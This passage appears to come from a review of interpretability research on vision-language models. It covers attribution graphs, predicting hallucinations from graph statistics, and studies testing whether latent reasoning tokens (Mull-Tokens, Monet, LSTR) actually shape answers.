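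Computing time is another obstacle to tracing written reasoning. A graph that explains one token takes about 20 minutes on an H100 graphics processor. Collecting examples to interpret the graph's roughly 1,000 features takes another 20 processor-hours. A 100-token chain of thought would need about 33 processor-hours for the graphs and up to 2,000 for the features, though fewer if the same features recur across graphs.

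### Can the graphs predict hallucinations?

In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) looked for a measurable difference between the graphs of accurate and hallucinated answers. They trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders for the same Gemma model, with 40,960 features per layer.

First they checked whether the features identify the right parts of a picture. They multiplied each feature's activation by its estimated effect on a chosen word, added up the products for each patch, and erased the ten highest-scoring patches. In the examples shown, erasing the patches chosen with transcoders lowered the word's probability more than erasing those chosen with sparse autoencoders. Both methods reconstructed the MLP's output about equally well, so the difference probably comes from what each was trained to imitate.

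As a control, the researchers paired irrelevant pictures with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Erasing the top patches then had almost no effect, but this is little evidence that the method picks the right patches, because erasing any patches should have no effect when the picture doesn't matter. The graphs are more informative, since they showed hardly any connection between the picture and the answer.

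To study hallucinations, the researchers used 150 answers to HaloQuest benchmark questions. GPT-5 had labeled 100 of the answers as hallucinated. The researchers summarized each answer's graphs with five numbers, including how far apart connected tokens are in the text and how evenly activation is spread over the features. The average token distance was 69.6 for correct answers and 64.5 for hallucinated ones. The strongest feature accounted for 5.0% of the activation in correct answers and 5.3% in hallucinated ones.

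A simple classifier trained on the five numbers reached an AUC of 0.68, where chance is 0.5. With only 150 answers, the margin of error is about ±0.09. The researchers compared the classifier with random guessing and with always predicting a hallucination, which are very weak baselines. The model's own probability for its answer takes almost no computation and might do as well. Answer length is also worth checking, since longer answers allow longer distances between tokens.

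None of the five numbers depends on what any feature means. Even a much better classifier of this type would only flag an answer as suspicious, and someone would still have to examine the graph to find the invented object and its cause.

### Reasoning that isn't in words

All these comparisons need a written sentence to check against the image, but some newer models do part of their reasoning in hidden states that they never turn into words. Researchers call this latent reasoning. The model produces or fills a few "latent tokens" before writing its answer. In latent visual reasoning, these tokens are supposed to hold something like a mental picture, such as a close-up of the bowl or a rotated puzzle piece.

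Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues built a version called Mull-Tokens, which adds about 20 special tokens after the question. They train it in three stages. In the first, they train each special token on worked examples that mix text and pictures, either to predict the next word of the reasoning or to match the vector of the next picture. In the second, they drop these targets and train only on the final answer, so the tokens can hold whatever helps. The third uses reinforcement learning.

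After the second stage, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 53.9% on a set of spatial benchmarks, compared with 50.9% after training on answers alone and 48.9% after training with written reasoning. On the BLINK benchmark, accuracy was 66.8% with the first stage and 59.2% without it, so the tokens do more than provide extra computation. However, using only text in the first stage gave 65.9%, which suggests that pictures contributed little to this gain.

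Ray and colleagues say that nobody can decode these tokens directly into something readable. They suggest having the model write an explanation after using the tokens. With this added step, the model still answered more accurately than with written reasoning alone (51.1% versus 48.9%). But nothing in the training makes the explanation describe what happened in the tokens, so it may not be faithful, a problem that written reasoning already has, and the tokens add a step that readers can't see.

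### Do latent tokens affect the answer?

In several other models, the latent tokens matter very little. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses causal mediation analysis to examine two links, one from the input X to the latent tokens Z and one from Z to the answer Y. If the model reasons through these tokens, changing X should change Z, and changing Z should change Y.

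To test the first link, they ran three models, Monet, LVR and Mirage, on different pictures and questions and compared the resulting latent tokens. Tokens at the same position were very similar across inputs, even for different kinds of task, and became more alike as the reasoning went on. The latent tokens within a single answer also converged, by the second step in LVR and the fifth in Monet. Ordinary text and image tokens stayed distinct.

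To test the second link, the researchers replaced all of Monet's latent tokens with one vector that was the same for every question. Accuracy rose by 0.5% on one benchmark and fell by 1.0% and 0.7% on two others. Replacing Mirage's tokens with random noise also made little difference. In a third test, the researchers gave Monet only the latent tokens and asked 30 new questions about the same part of each picture. It did worse than guessing from the question text, although it answered well when it had the picture.

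*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) found the same in four models, including Monet and LVR, and then looked for the cause. Most training examples use a cropped part of the picture as the target for the latent tokens. The model already has the whole picture, so it can answer without the tokens. To make the tokens useful, the researchers hid the relevant region in the input but still supplied latent tokens computed from it. A model trained this way got 75% right with the correct tokens and 59% to 61% with uninformative ones.

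They also trained a model on puzzles with rotating shapes like those in Tetris, where the latent tokens encode the rotation. The model learned to use the tokens, solving 86% of the puzzles when given the correct ones. But it did not learn to produce them, and with its own tokens it solved 33%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

Neither study tested Mull-Tokens, which work somewhat differently. Ray and colleagues' results show that training the tokens on reasoning helps, but they don't show that the tokens' content matters for a given question. Replacing the tokens' hidden states with those from another question would test this.

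Li and colleagues instead put the imagined steps back into words. They turned the intermediate pictures in Monet's training data into written descriptions, such as what zooming in on a region would show, and trained a model on those. The model beat Monet by 4.0% and 4.9% on two benchmarks. *Thinking Without Images* (2026) also has the model describe imagined pictures in text, partly because readers can follow the descriptions.

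### Looking for shared features in latent tokens

Researchers could run a sparse autoencoder on latent tokens and look for a "bowl" feature that is also active on the picture. Nobody seems to have published this test. It would probably reveal little in models like Monet, because if the latent tokens are nearly the same for a bowl and a bus, their features must be too. An autoencoder trained on ordinary tokens may also reconstruct latent tokens poorly, since latent tokens can occupy a different part of the space. Viveiros and colleagues' Tetris model would be a better place to start, because it uses the correct tokens when given them and the researchers know which rotation those tokens encode.

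Another approach is to make the latent steps sparse from the start. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dense States*, do this for math problems in text with a system called LSTR. Each latent step stands for a fixed number of words of reasoning, and a transcoder predicts the next step from the current hidden state h:

s = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(h − μ) + b_enc))

next step = W_skip h + W_dec s + b

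The vector μ is the average hidden state. TopK keeps 128 features, which are meant to capture the reasoning, while the term W_skip h carries over whatever changes predictably from step to step.

With two words per step, a version built on Llama-3.2-1B solved 40.2% of grade-school problems. CoLaR, a similar system without sparse features, solved 40.1%, so the sparse features didn't lower accuracy. But ordinary written reasoning solved 49.4%. On the harder MATH benchmark, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was much larger (15.9% with sparse features versus 35.2% with written reasoning).

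The term W_skip h is a dense route around the features, like the one in SegCompass, but here the researchers switched off each route separately. Accuracy averaged over four benchmarks was 48.4% with both routes, 43.9% with only the dense route and 47.3% with only the sparse route. The sparse features therefore contribute something, but the model keeps most of its accuracy without them. The sparse-only version is more promising for interpretability because it loses about one point of accuracy and every latent step is a list of features.

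The meaning of the features is less clear. Wang and colleagues label each feature with the words whose embeddings point in the directions closest to its own. In one problem, the early steps activated features labeled "10", "/" and "2", and later steps activated "15". Strengthening a single multiplication feature led to a wrong answer, but general damage to the hidden state could do the same. The result would be more convincing if the model gave the specific wrong answer that an extra multiplication produces.

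LSTR handles only text, and Wang and colleagues leave multimodal models to future work, so nobody has yet shown that shared features can be read in latent visual reasoning. The swap of bowl for plate proposed earlier for written reasoning would also suit a visual version of LSTR. Restoring the "bowl" feature in the latent steps should bring back the answer "a bowl", even though the picture shows a plate.
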